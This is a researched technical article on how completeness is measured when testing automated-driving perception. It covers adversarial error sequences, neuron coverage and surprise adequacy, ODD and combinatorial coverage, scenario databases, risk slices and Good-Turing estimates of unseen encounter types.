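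A combination of perception errors can cause a collision even when the average error rate is low. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) first tuned a simulated driving system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical detector errors per scenario. They then searched for sequences of errors that would cause a collision while keeping the perception score (NDS) as high as possible, and found them in all five traffic scenarios they tried. In a left turn across traffic, one missed detection among 384 and position errors averaging 12 centimetres caused a collision, with an NDS of 0.95 out of 1. Most of the sequences scored higher than 99 per cent of the real detector's results on recorded drives.

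So a high detection score does not rule out a collision. The experiment cannot measure how often such error sequences occur on the road. Small random changes to the errors usually prevented the collision, which suggests that each sequence is rare, but nobody can add up the probabilities of all of them.

### Ten misses in a row

Consecutive misses are more dangerous than the same number of scattered misses, but precision and recall are the same for both. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5 per cent of images and the camera takes ten images a second. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. Suppose instead that low sun makes the detector miss the pedestrian throughout one encounter in twenty, and that it never misses anyone otherwise. Recall is still 95 per cent, but the probability of ten misses in a row is 1 in 20.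 Occlusion can also cause consecutive misses.

The tracker widens the difference between scattered misses and a long run of misses. In the system that Sadeghi and colleagues tested, the tracker kept an object for one second after the last detection, so it would keep a pedestrian through scattered misses but drop the pedestrian during a long run. They therefore also used a version of NDS that penalises the longest unbroken run of misses for each object.

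Long runs of misses occur in recorded data. Kaul and colleagues describe a car directly ahead that a detector using both camera and lidar failed to match for about 16 seconds, and another that it missed for 38 labelled frames in a row, or about 19 seconds. Some of these misses may be due to the matching rule, which counts a box 2.1 metres off as a miss. Even so, testers should count encounters instead of images. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a one-second run of misses to show that such runs occur in fewer than one encounter in 1,000.

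Sun glare that prevents the detector from detecting a pedestrian may also hide her from the person labelling the images. She is then missing from both the detections and the labels, so the test records no error. Hoss notes that a separate reference sensor, such as a camera on a drone, can reveal what the car's own sensors cannot see. It also introduces errors, because testers have to convert its measurements to the car's point of view, and an error of one degree in a sensor's direction shifts an object 60 metres away by about a metre.

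Ordinary labelling mistakes also limit what a test can prove. If annotators overlook one pedestrian in 100, agreement with their labels cannot show that the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000, because the overlooked pedestrians are probably the ones who are hard to see. Hoss suggests checking the labels against a more accurate reference and publishing their error rate.

### When there is no object list

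If an end-to-end model outputs only a path, testers can't count missed objects. If it also produces an object list as a side task, they can still score that list. Liao and colleagues retrained one such model, SparseDrive, to give more weight to the near side of each object. Its standard detection score (NDS) fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent, but the share of its planned paths that led to a collision also fell, from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, apparently because perception improved where it mattered for the path.

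Without a list, testers can compare the planned path with the one a human driver took in a recording. This takes little effort, but the recording does not change in response to the model's output, so small errors cannot build up as they would on the road. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that these offline errors correlate poorly with driving performance in simulation, even more poorly than earlier work had found. Giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain raised the correlation by 13 per cent in the CARLA simulator.

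The alternative is to let the model drive in simulation and score it on the rules it breaks. *ScenicRules* (2026) ranks the rules and gives each a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. With four rules in strict order and collisions ranked first, a collision counts 8 and the other three violations together count 7, so a collision always scores worse than breaking all the other rules. The choice of rules matters because, according to *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a planner can score almost perfectly on conventional benchmarks while systematically breaking traffic rules. That benchmark counts a sign as obeyed only if the car also reaches its destination, because if the car gets stuck halfway through a turn, there is no way to tell whether it would have obeyed the sign.

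Tests of a vehicle's path measure the driving behaviour that finally matters, but each test provides less information about perception. A recording with 1,000 labelled pedestrians gives 1,000 checks of an object list, but it gives a check of the path only where a pedestrian should have changed it. Even then, a model that missed the pedestrian may pass because it was slowing down for a red light.

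## Can test completeness be measured inside the neural network?

A miss rate measures how a detector performed on the tests it was given, but not whether those tests were enough. For hand-written software, engineers judge that partly by coverage. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that ran at least once during testing. Branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes that occurred during testing, so an "if" counts fully only when its condition has been both true and false. Although high coverage doesn't prove a program correct, low coverage reveals a definite gap in the tests, because they can't expose a mistake in a line that never ran.

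Because a single image runs nearly all of a network's code, researchers have tried to count something else inside the network, usually its neurons.

### Neuron coverage

A neuron is one small calculation in the network. It takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple function and passes the result on. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, counted a neuron as activated when its output exceeds a chosen threshold *t*. They defined neuron coverage as

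number of neurons that at least one test input activates / number of neurons in the network

Suppose a toy network has four neurons and the testers have three images.

| Image | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parked car | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0, the images activate A, B and C, so neuron coverage is 75 per cent. Coverage falls to 50 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 and to 25 per cent at 0.75, where only A counts as activated. The network and the images are the same in all three cases, and the definition of neuron coverage gives no basis for choosing the threshold.

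Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three of which steer a car from camera images. For most of them, one random input ran all the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. They assumed that the remaining neurons represented rules the network had learned but nobody had tested. They then altered images to activate more neurons and, at the same time, make similar networks disagree, which exposed thousands of errors. One steering network correctly turned left on one image but turned right, into a guard rail, on a slightly darker copy. It is unclear whether activating more neurons was responsible for finding these errors, because the search also looked for disagreements directly.

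### Finer criteria

Pei and colleagues illustrate the danger of poor coverage with an imagined network that classifies a clown as a car. Ordinary testing would miss this error because pictures that combine "nose" and "red" are very rare. Neuron coverage wouldn't reveal the gap either, because an ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron and a red car activates the "red" one. Both neurons then count as covered even if the test set contains no clown.

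Later criteria ask for more than a single activation. Several of them use the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data. If that range was 0 to 1 for every neuron in the toy network, the three images give these results:

| Criterion | What the tests have to reach | Toy result |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Each of *k* equal sections of every neuron's training range | With *k* = 5, neuron B reaches 3 of its 5 sections |
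| Boundary coverage | Outputs below and above every neuron's training range | 0 of 8 regions |
| Strong activation coverage | Outputs above every neuron's training range | 0 of 4 regions |
| Top-k coverage | Every neuron among the *k* most active in its layer | With *k* = 1, A and B, so 2 of 4 |

Another group of criteria adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which engineers use for safety-critical software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. For the rule "brake if the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds and the speed is above 10 km/h", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one with each condition false while the other stays true. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) explains that *sign-sign coverage* applies the same idea to pairs of neurons in neighbouring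 layers. The tests have to show that a change in the sign of one neuron's output can by itself change the sign of the other's. Two layers of 1,000 neurons each contain a million such pairs.

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen coverage criteria published between 2017 and 2024. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that reports six of them side by side. A tester can therefore get very different coverage percentages for the same images, depending on the criterion.

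### Surprise adequacy

Surprise adequacy measures how much the network's response to an input differs from its responses to the training data, rather than counting neurons. Testers run the network on an image and store the outputs of a chosen layer as a list of numbers, called the activation trace. They then measure the distance between this trace and the traces of the training images. An image with a large distance is surprising, meaning the network has had less training on similar images.

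One version uses the Mahalanobis distance. If *a* is the new trace, *μ* the average training trace and *S* the covariance matrix, which records how the neurons vary together, the surprise is

√[(*a* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*a* − *μ*)]

Suppose two neurons each have a standard deviation of 1 and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image that puts both one unit above average scores about 1.0. An image that puts one neuron a unit above average and the other a unit below is just as far from the average in a straight line, but it scores about 4.5 because training images hardly ever produce that pattern.

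In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) tried this at Hyundai on a network that assigns every pixel of a driving scene to a class such as road, lane marking or vehicle. They estimate that labelling one second of video by hand would cost roughly 300 to 600 dollars at public prices. They trained the network on 16,549 images and compared surprise with accuracy, measured as IoU, on 2,186 others. The rank correlation was −0.72 for the road, −0.61 for road markings, −0.56 for vehicles and −0.46 for lanes, where −1 would mean that accuracy always falls as surprise rises. Complex shadows, groups of vehicles and strong headlights at night produced high surprise.

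Engineers could use this to label fewer images. If they left the least surprising half unlabelled and assumed the network was right about them, fewer than 5 per cent of the skipped images would have had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings. This is useful for a development team but harder to defend in a safety argument, because the network gets the few bad images in the skipped half wrong even though they measure as unsurprising.

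The method may also fail to flag objects that the network misses. On an unlabelled image, it scores each class over the pixels the network assigned to that class. If the network labels an entire car as road, none of the car's pixels are scored as vehicle, and the error can show up only as unusual-looking road. The Hyundai network also had no pedestrian class, so the trial provides no evidence about pedestrians.

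Surprise was less useful for choosing new training images than for choosing which images to label. Adding 10 per cent more images raised the IoU for vehicle bodies from 0.383 to 0.433 with highly surprising images, 0.431 with unsurprising ones and 0.425 with randomly chosen ones. With 30 per cent more, the randomly chosen images did best. Each figure comes from one training run, so the differences between the three selections mean little.

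A surprise score ranks individual images. To measure completeness with it, testers divide a range of scores into intervals and count how many intervals the test set reaches. This measure is called surprise coverage. Testers have to choose the upper end of the range.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

A coverage measure used to decide when to stop testing should not reach its maximum too early. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100 per cent, and adds that errors in unusual cases still remain to be found at that point. The threshold again makes a large difference. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured eight networks on ordinary test images and found average coverage of 86 per cent at a threshold of 0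 and 1.2 per cent at 0.75.

They then tested whether higher coverage correlates with more detected faults. They applied adversarial attacks, which make small computed changes to an image to produce a wrong output, to sets of 100 images. To these attacks they added a term that spreads activity more evenly over the neurons and so tends to raise coverage. They produced 2,095 test sets by varying the network, the attack, the strength of this term and other settings. They computed each set's coverage at several thresholds and counted a successful attack as a detected fault.

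Harel-Canada and colleagues calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and attack success. Only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. The two strongly positive correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, came from the same attack on the same network, which reads handwritten digits. When they lowered the activation threshold to 0, the correlation for that network became −0.67. On two networks that predict steering angles, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30.

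This result is partly due to the design, because an attack that has to raise coverage as well as cause errors will probably cause fewer errors. The average success rate did fall from 65 to 35 per cent as the coverage term grew stronger. But a tester who tries to improve a coverage score faces the same trade-off. The higher-coverage images were also often less realistic, and the network's predictions for them were sometimes unevenly spread across classes. In one test on digits, all ten digits were equally common at the start, but after coverage was raised by about 40 per cent, the network read 45 per cent of the images as an 8. Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran DeepXplore and a similar tool, DeepTest, and found that many of the generated driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels.

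Other studies of classifiers reached similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared 100 networks and found that those with higher coverage were not reliably harder to fool. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that, in the earlier successes, the search for adversarial images found the faults and the high coverage was a by-product of that search.

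In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) tested a street-scene detector, a harder case than a digit classifier. They trained the detector, YOLOv3, on 10,000 images of crowds and kept 5,000 others for finding faults. They changed the brightness, sharpness, position and scale of these images, or applied adversarial attacks to them, and recorded a fault whenever the detection score dropped sharply. They then retrained the detector, in some runs on every image that had caused a fault and in others only on those that had also raised coverage.

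Retraining produced average relative gains in mAP of 26 to 64 per cent, depending on the kind of disturbance. Pavlitskaya and colleagues found no evidence that selecting images by coverage increased these gains. This comparison is more useful than a correlation because the runs differed only in the factor being tested. But it covers one older detector and three of the simpler criteria, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from better criteria.

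### What later criteria can do

There is some evidence on the other side. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) found in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* that a coverage-driven search was less effective than an ordinary adversarial attack. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the comparison and got the same result, but also found that retraining on the attack images did not repair the faults the coverage-driven search had exposed. So the two methods find partly different faults, and a tester might want to use both. *NPC* (2022), which proposes a criterion based on paths through the network, reports that even plain neuron coverage rose when a test set contained more ordinary images that the network misread.

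Yuan and colleagues introduced neural coverage (NLC) in 2023 in response to these criticisms. It doesn't use a threshold. For each layer of *m* neurons, it adds up the absolute values of the entries in the covariance matrix of the neurons' outputs and divides by *m*². The NLC score is the sum over the layers. A test set scores highly if it makes the neurons' outputs vary widely, both individually and together. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC outperformed the older criteria.

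Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute that Yuan and colleagues' score measures coverage at all. Kim also led the Hyundai trial and helped to devise surprise adequacy, a rival approach. Suppose two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10. The variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though no test was removed. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Running +5 and −5 first gives a final score of 62.5, while running them last gives 100. On real image classifiers, reshuffling the same test images changed the score by up to 10.4 per cent.

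NLC also has no maximum, so no value shows that testing is sufficient. In every network that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed over 89 per cent of the total, so the total mostly reflects that layer, although NLC was intended to measure coverage layer by layer.

Kim and colleagues also question the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that slightly disturbed images which don't fool the network are a weaker test than the original images, and counted it in NLC's favour that it ranked them lower. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption with 101 mutants, copies of a network with deliberately planted faults. The original images exposed 44 of them and disturbed versions exposed 46. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the assumed ranking doesn't always hold.

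Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can still guide tools that generate tests and may help to compare test sets. The Hyundai results support a similar use of surprise adequacy, to decide which recordings are worth a person's time. Such a ranking can be useful even when no score would show that testing is complete. Researchers mostly don't know whether it finds the faults that matter on the road because, as Kim and colleagues point out, they have judged coverage criteria almost entirely by adversarial images and hardly at all by ordinary images that a network gets wrong.

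### Why activating a neuron proves so little

Programmers write a branch when they decide that two situations need different treatment. When a test executes the branch, the tester can look up what should happen there and check that it did. If no test executes it, the tester can read the condition and write a test that will. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that, even for ordinary software, research has found that coverage may not correlate with finding defects.

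Nobody designs an individual neuron to meet a requirement, and Pei and colleagues concede in a footnote that one can't always match a neuron to a particular object or property. So when an image activates a neuron, the tester has no specification of what that neuron should have done and hasn't shown that any requirement was tested. An inactive neuron is at most a hint that the test set is missing something. The tester can look for training images that activate it and check whether they show something the test set lacks.

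Neuron coverage is an even weaker measure of completeness because it ignores combinations of neurons. One image that activates all four neurons of the toy network gives 100 per cent neuron coverage but exercises only one of the 16 patterns of active and inactive neurons. A network with 300 neurons has more patterns than there are atoms in the observable universe, and most of them correspond to no scene that a camera will ever record.

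Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that criteria tied to a network's structure take a lot of effort to apply when developers retrain it often. After retraining, a given neuron may respond to something entirely different, so the team has to measure again, and the new percentage isn't comparable with the old one.

The most serious limitation of measuring completeness inside the network is that it can't reveal what the network never learned. If the training images contained nobody in a wheelchair, there may be no neuron that responds to wheelchairs, and a test set without wheelchairs can still activate every neuron. Statement coverage similarly can't reveal code that a programmer forgot to write, but written software usually has a requirements document that would show the omission. For a learned component, somebody has to list the road users,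 weather and manoeuvres that the tests must include, because no measurement inside the network can supply that list.

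## Can test completeness be measured against the conditions on the road?

Testers can start from the operational design domain (ODD) instead of the network. They list road conditions such as lighting, weather and type of road user, then check which of these conditions, and which combinations of them, their tests include. Engineers can see from a gap such as "cyclist at night" what to record next, which they can't see from an inactive neuron. It is harder to decide when the list is long enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, found no participant who reported an established method for telling when scenario coverage is sufficient.

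### Counting combinations

Suppose testers describe every image of a pedestrian by six attributes: lighting, weather, road type, distance, clothing and how much of the person is hidden. If each attribute has four values, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible combinations. A test set that contains each of the 24 individual values may include night scenes and rain without including a rainy night.

Combinatorial coverage is a compromise between the two. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the share of all valid combinations of *t* values that appear in the data. With six attributes of four values each, there are 15 ways to choose two attributes and 16 pairs of values for each choice, or 240 pairs (*t* = 2). There are 20 × 64 = 1,280 triples (*t* = 3). Because each image contains 15 pairs, about 20 well-chosen images can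 cover all 240. Covering every triple takes at least 64 images.

A smaller example, with three attributes of two values each, shows what pairwise coverage misses.

| Image | Lighting | Weather | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Light |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Dark |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Dark |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Light |

These four images contain all 12 pairs, so pairwise coverage is 100 per cent, but none shows a pedestrian in dark clothing on a rainy night. If the detector fails only when all three conditions coincide, the tests will not reveal the failure. In the larger example, 20 images contain at most 400 of the 1,280 triples.

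Leaving some combinations of inputs untested may matter less for ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs was enough to find more than 90 per cent of failures. It proposes testing object detectors in the same way, since gaps in the training data may make a network sensitive to particular combinations. But the 90 per cent figure may not apply to detectors, because programmers usually write conditions that involve only a few variables, while a detector's output depends on thousands of pixels at once.

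Engineers can also use the list of missing combinations to create new tests. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a trial on a camera-based perception unit in which adding six synthetic images to five recorded ones covered every pair of conditions. Engineers can also use the method to require more images for more important combinations. Full coverage may not be feasible for larger combinations.

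### What a covered cell proves

Distance and brightness vary continuously, so testers have to divide them into ranges to make them countable, and the number of combinations of ranges grows quickly. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency requires test data for learned components to cover the whole ODD. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this coverage for a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches.

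Dividing the system's five inputs into ranges gave 55 million cells. Stefani and colleagues ignored differences in two of the inputs, the previous advice and the other aircraft's climb rate, which left 192,000 cells. They then removed encounters that they judged could not end in a near-collision. For example, an aircraft that changes height by at most 3,200 feet a minute can close a gap of 533 feet in ten seconds. If a near-collision means coming within 100 feet, a gap of more than 633 feet is safe with ten seconds left. They also removed aircraft that were already moving apart vertically. This removal is more doubtful, because a faulty system could advise a pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft.

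The existing data contained 1.97 million points but covered only 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 cells, or 2.6 per cent. The data were not collected with coverage in mind, so a low figure was expected. The result still shows that a large dataset can be concentrated in a small part of the ODD.

Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered once it contains a single data point, and they call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. For a pedestrian detector, the only image in the cell "night, rain, dark clothing" might be an easy case, such as someone standing under a street lamp ten metres away. The cell would count as covered even if the detector missed that person, so a detector could fail every test in a set with 100 per cent coverage.

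Measuring the pass rate in every cell takes far more data. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate in one cell is below 1 per cent takes about 300 independent encounters without a miss. Doing this for all 4,096 combinations in the pedestrian example would take about 1.2 million encounters. The 240 pairs could take as few as 4,800, because each encounter counts towards 15 pairs. However, a good average for "night and rain" could then hide a poor result for dark clothing on rainy nights.

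The cells are also only as reliable as the tags that assign images to them, and tagging errors distort the cells for rare conditions most. Suppose software that tags images for fog finds all 20 foggy images in a collection but wrongly tags 1 per cent of the 10,000 clear ones as foggy. The "fog" cell then contains 120 images, of which 100 show no fog.

### Gaps in the training data

The same counting can show what a network had no chance to learn. *Systematic Training and Testing* describes a measure called set difference combinatorial coverage, which compares two sets of data with each other instead of with a complete list. It is

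number of combinations in the second set but not in the first / number of combinations in the second set

Suppose the first set is the training data and the second is a month of recordings from the road. If the recordings contain 200 of the 240 pairs, and 30 of those 200 never occurred in training, the gap is 30/200, or 0.15. The gap would be 0 if the training data contained every pair found on the road, and 1 if it contained none of them.

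Teams often split one collection of images into a training part and a test part. The gap between the two may then be close to zero even though both lack snow. Comparing the training data with independent recordings from the intended roads is more informative. Comparing the training data with the written ODD also reveals conditions that the recordings missed.

A gap doesn't show that the network fails there. A detector may work well on cyclists in fog if it has learned about cyclists and fog separately, but may fail on a combination that occurs thousands of times in the training data. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes other researchers' criticism of earlier uses of combinatorial coverage in deep learning. The measure also can't reveal a missing attribute. If nobody recorded whether pedestrians used wheelchairs,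 the gap can be zero even though the training data contain no wheelchair users.

### Situation coverage

Situation coverage extends this kind of counting to the whole vehicle's state and surroundings. Testers list the factors that could affect the vehicle, give each a few possible values, and build a table with one row for each combination.

In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) use such grids to write requirements instead of tests. They list 22 causes of poor camera images, such as a scratched lens, low light or a distorting windscreen, and sort them into five groups. A lens scratch, for example, can be absent, tolerable for the network or bad enough to impair detection. Each row of the grid becomes a set of conditions attached to an ordinary requirement. One requirement is that the detector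 must correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away, under all the conditions in a given row.

The five grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows after contradictory rows are removed, or 252 in total. This is manageable only because each grid combines causes within one group. Scratches belong to "usage" and low light to "environment", so no row combines a scratched lens with darkness, when headlights would make the scratch glare. Combining all five grids would produce about 81 million rows. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical rows to future work, and their position paper reports no experiment.

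A second study from the same group at the University of York, *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025), adds probabilities to the grid. It describes a warehouse vehicle's situation using four yes-or-no factors: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, whether there is a fixed obstacle, whether there is a person and whether there is another vehicle. That gives 16 situations. For each one, the study estimates the probability that it continues, changes into another situation or ends in a failure such as a collision. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current situation. Software can then calculate the probability of failure from any starting point.

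When nothing is near the vehicle, its probability of failure in a single step is 1 per cent. If the situation never changed, the probability of failure over nine steps would be about 9 per cent. The model's figure is 20 per cent, because a person or another vehicle may appear during those steps. A plain coverage grid would not show this increase, since it treats every situation separately.

The figures seem to be illustrative, since a vehicle that failed this often is unlikely to be in use. The model also gives a lower risk when a person and another vehicle are present (22 per cent) than when only the other vehicle is (44 per cent). More importantly, Proma and colleagues drop any situation that did not occur in testing. In their example, these are the four situations with an obstacle present while the vehicle passes through a door. The calculation assigns no risk to them, although the paper's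 own hazard analysis singled out doorways as critical.

### Scenario databases and traffic graphs

A grid describes single moments, but many hazards develop over several seconds. Developers therefore collect scenarios from recorded traffic and sort them into categories such as "cut-in", in which another vehicle changes lanes to just ahead of the automated vehicle.

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, propose several measures for such a collection. One uses tags, for example "truck" or "vehicle on the left". If *N* is the number of scenarios in a category that carry a given tag, and testers want at least *n* of them, coverage is

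sum over all tag and category pairs of min(*n*, *N*) / (*n* × number of pairs)

With four pairs, *n* = 10 and counts of 500, 30, 10 and 4, coverage is (10 + 10 + 10 + 4)/40 = 85 per cent. The surplus in the first pair doesn't compensate for the shortage in the last.

De Gelder and colleagues applied this to highD, a public dataset of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories and used 18 tags. Coverage was 100 per cent for *n* = 10. But the tags describe only the type, position and movement of vehicles, so this result does not measure coverage of weather or lighting conditions.

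Their second kind of measure is the share of the recorded traffic that the categories account for. At about 25 per cent of the recorded moments, no scenario from the ten categories was taking place. This measure can expose events missing from the list of categories. Here the gap had a harmless explanation, and adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would bring coverage to 100 per cent. But coverage can easily rise without new data, because a broad enough category will include whatever is left over. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from completeness, and leave open how to show that the recordings contain everything relevant.

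Extracting scenarios usually requires a separate rule for each category. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) instead turns each moment of traffic into a graph. Each road user is a node, and lines between nodes show who is following, beside or facing whom. Software then searches these graphs for small patterns. Mühlenstädt and Bause defined 18 patterns by hand, which covered 62 per cent of the nodes.

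The method is most useful for comparing two collections of scenes. Mühlenstädt and Bause compared 17,000 real scenes from the Argoverse 2 dataset with 2,050 scenes they generated in the CARLA simulator.

| Pattern | Real scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle follows another, nobody else near | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Vehicle ahead leaves the lane at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |

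The last pattern can be dangerous because the departing vehicle may have blocked the following car's view of something ahead. It occurred in only about six of the simulated scenes, so a developer who relied on randomly generated traffic would hardly have tested it.

For patterns that nobody has defined, Mühlenstädt and Bause trained a neural network to convert each graph into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes get similar numbers. Testers can then look for real scenes whose numbers are not close to those of any simulated scene. They don't need a list of patterns, but the result depends on which scenes another learned component places close together. The graphs also contain no images, so a junction at noon and the same junction in fog have identical graphs. The method therefore measures the variety of traffic, and other measures are needed for the variety of what the camera sees.

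### Coverage of risk slices

No team can test every combination of conditions, so some testers concentrate on the conditions they consider most dangerous. They define named subsets of the test data, called slices (night scenes, for example), and check that each contains enough examples. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) describes a procedure for this called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC). Hüger works at CARIAD, the Volkswagen Group's software company.

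A language model first suggests dangerous conditions, and engineers review the suggestions. They give each slice, the set of images that share a condition, a weight that rises with how much harm a miss could cause, how common the condition is, how hard detection is and how likely people are to trust the system too much. Software tags the images using simple signs such as low brightness. An image's risk score is the sum of the weights of the slices it belongs to, and the highest-scoring images form the test set. The report must state which slices have too few images to support a conclusion.

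Hüger tried this on 1,000 images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, of which 200 could go in the test set. He compared choosing the 200 at random, by a simple rule meant to imitate a person picking obvious difficulties, and by risk score.

| Slice | Weight | All 1,000 images | Random 200 | Simple rule 200 | Risk score 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian close to a vehicle, possibly hidden | 0.23 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 12.0% | 61.0% |
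| Night or low light | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 24.9% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Blur | 0.05 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 11.5% | 10.5% |

He then ran a small pedestrian detector, YOLOv8n, on each set and calculated a "critical failure discovery rate", the share of the 200 images that contain at least one missed pedestrian and belong to at least one slice. The rate was 34.0 per cent for the random set, 35.0 per cent for the simple rule and 98.5 per cent for the risk score.

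Much of this difference follows from the definition of a critical failure. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no slice and so had a risk score of zero. They could not count as critical failures even if the detector missed every pedestrian in them. A random set of 200 would contain about 73 of the other 366 images, which limits its expected score to about 37 per cent. The random set scored 34.0 per cent, or 68 images, so roughly 93 per cent of the images that could count did. Drawing all 200 images at random from the 366 would probably have given a score of around 93 per cent, and ranking by risk improved on that by only about five percentage points.

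The detector also missed 95.5 per cent of the labelled pedestrians in the random set and 87.3 per cent in the risk-based one. At such rates, almost any image with several pedestrians contains a miss, whatever the conditions. A trial with a detector that misses 5 per cent would be a much better test of whether the slices help testers find real weaknesses.

Another problem is that the tags for small, crowded and partly hidden pedestrians came from the detector's own output. If the detector misses the only pedestrian in a clear daytime image, the image gets none of these tags and scores zero, so RISC would leave out the kind of failure that testers most need to find. Hüger acknowledges that the tags may share the detector's weaknesses.

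Adding up weights can also exclude a rare slice completely. At least 249 images had the tag for small pedestrians and therefore scored 0.15 or more, so an image with only glare, which scored 0.11, could not be among the 200 selected. The risk score selected none of the three glare images, while the simple rule selected all of them. Hüger gave glare and blur lower weights partly because they were uncommon in the 1,000 images, so a shortage of data lowered the priority of collecting evidence about them. To prevent this, he suggests quotas for each slice.

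The reporting rule may be the most valuable part of RISC. Only two of the 1,000 images were taken at night, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about driving at night. Anyone who follows the procedure has to report this gap, which an average over all the images would have hidden.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

All these measures compare tests with a list, and the list may be incomplete. A statistical method can estimate how much is missing from the types of encounter collected so far. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces this method to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher.

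Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 encounters and sorted them into types, and 40 of the types occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter will be of a new type is

number of types seen once / number of observations = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4 per cent

We can see why by removing one encounter from the record and checking whether its type appears among the other 9,999. Exactly 40 of the 10,000 encounters have a type that does not appear among the others. Each of those 40 would have been of a new type if it had come last.

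The estimate of 0.4 per cent covers all unseen types together. Any single type with a probability above 0.03 per cent would very likely have turned up in 10,000 encounters, so the 0.4 per cent must be spread over at least a dozen types and perhaps over thousands. The estimate doesn't show what these types are or whether they are dangerous, and only the hazardous ones contribute to the remaining risk that ISO 21448 deals with. If one new type in 50 were hazardous, a new hazardous type would turn up about once in 12,500 encounters, but the figure of one in 50 would have to come from other evidence.

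The method can distinguish between two vehicles with the same failure count. In the earlier example, one vehicle had ten weaknesses and the other had 100,000, but each failed about ten times in a million miles. The first vehicle's ten failures would include only about four types seen once, so new kinds of failure should appear about four times per million miles from then on. The second vehicle's ten failures would almost certainly all be different, which implies that nearly all its future failures will also be new. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with such a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may be economically infeasible.

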